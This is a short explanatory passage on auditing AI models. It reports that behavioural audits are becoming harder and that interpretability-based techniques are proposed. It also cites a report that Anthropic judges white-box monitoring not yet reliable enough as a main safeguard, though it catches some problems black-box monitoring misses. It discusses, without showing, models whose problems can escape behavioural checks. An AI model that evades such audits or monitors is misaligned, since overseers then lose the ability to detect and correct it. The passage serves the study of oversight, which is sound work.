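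Behavioural audits are getting harder. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditors would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones, to keep up (quoted in VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Yet according to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article about Lindsey's post, Anthropic doesn't consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be its main safeguard, though it thinks the method can already catch some problems that black-box monitoring would miss.
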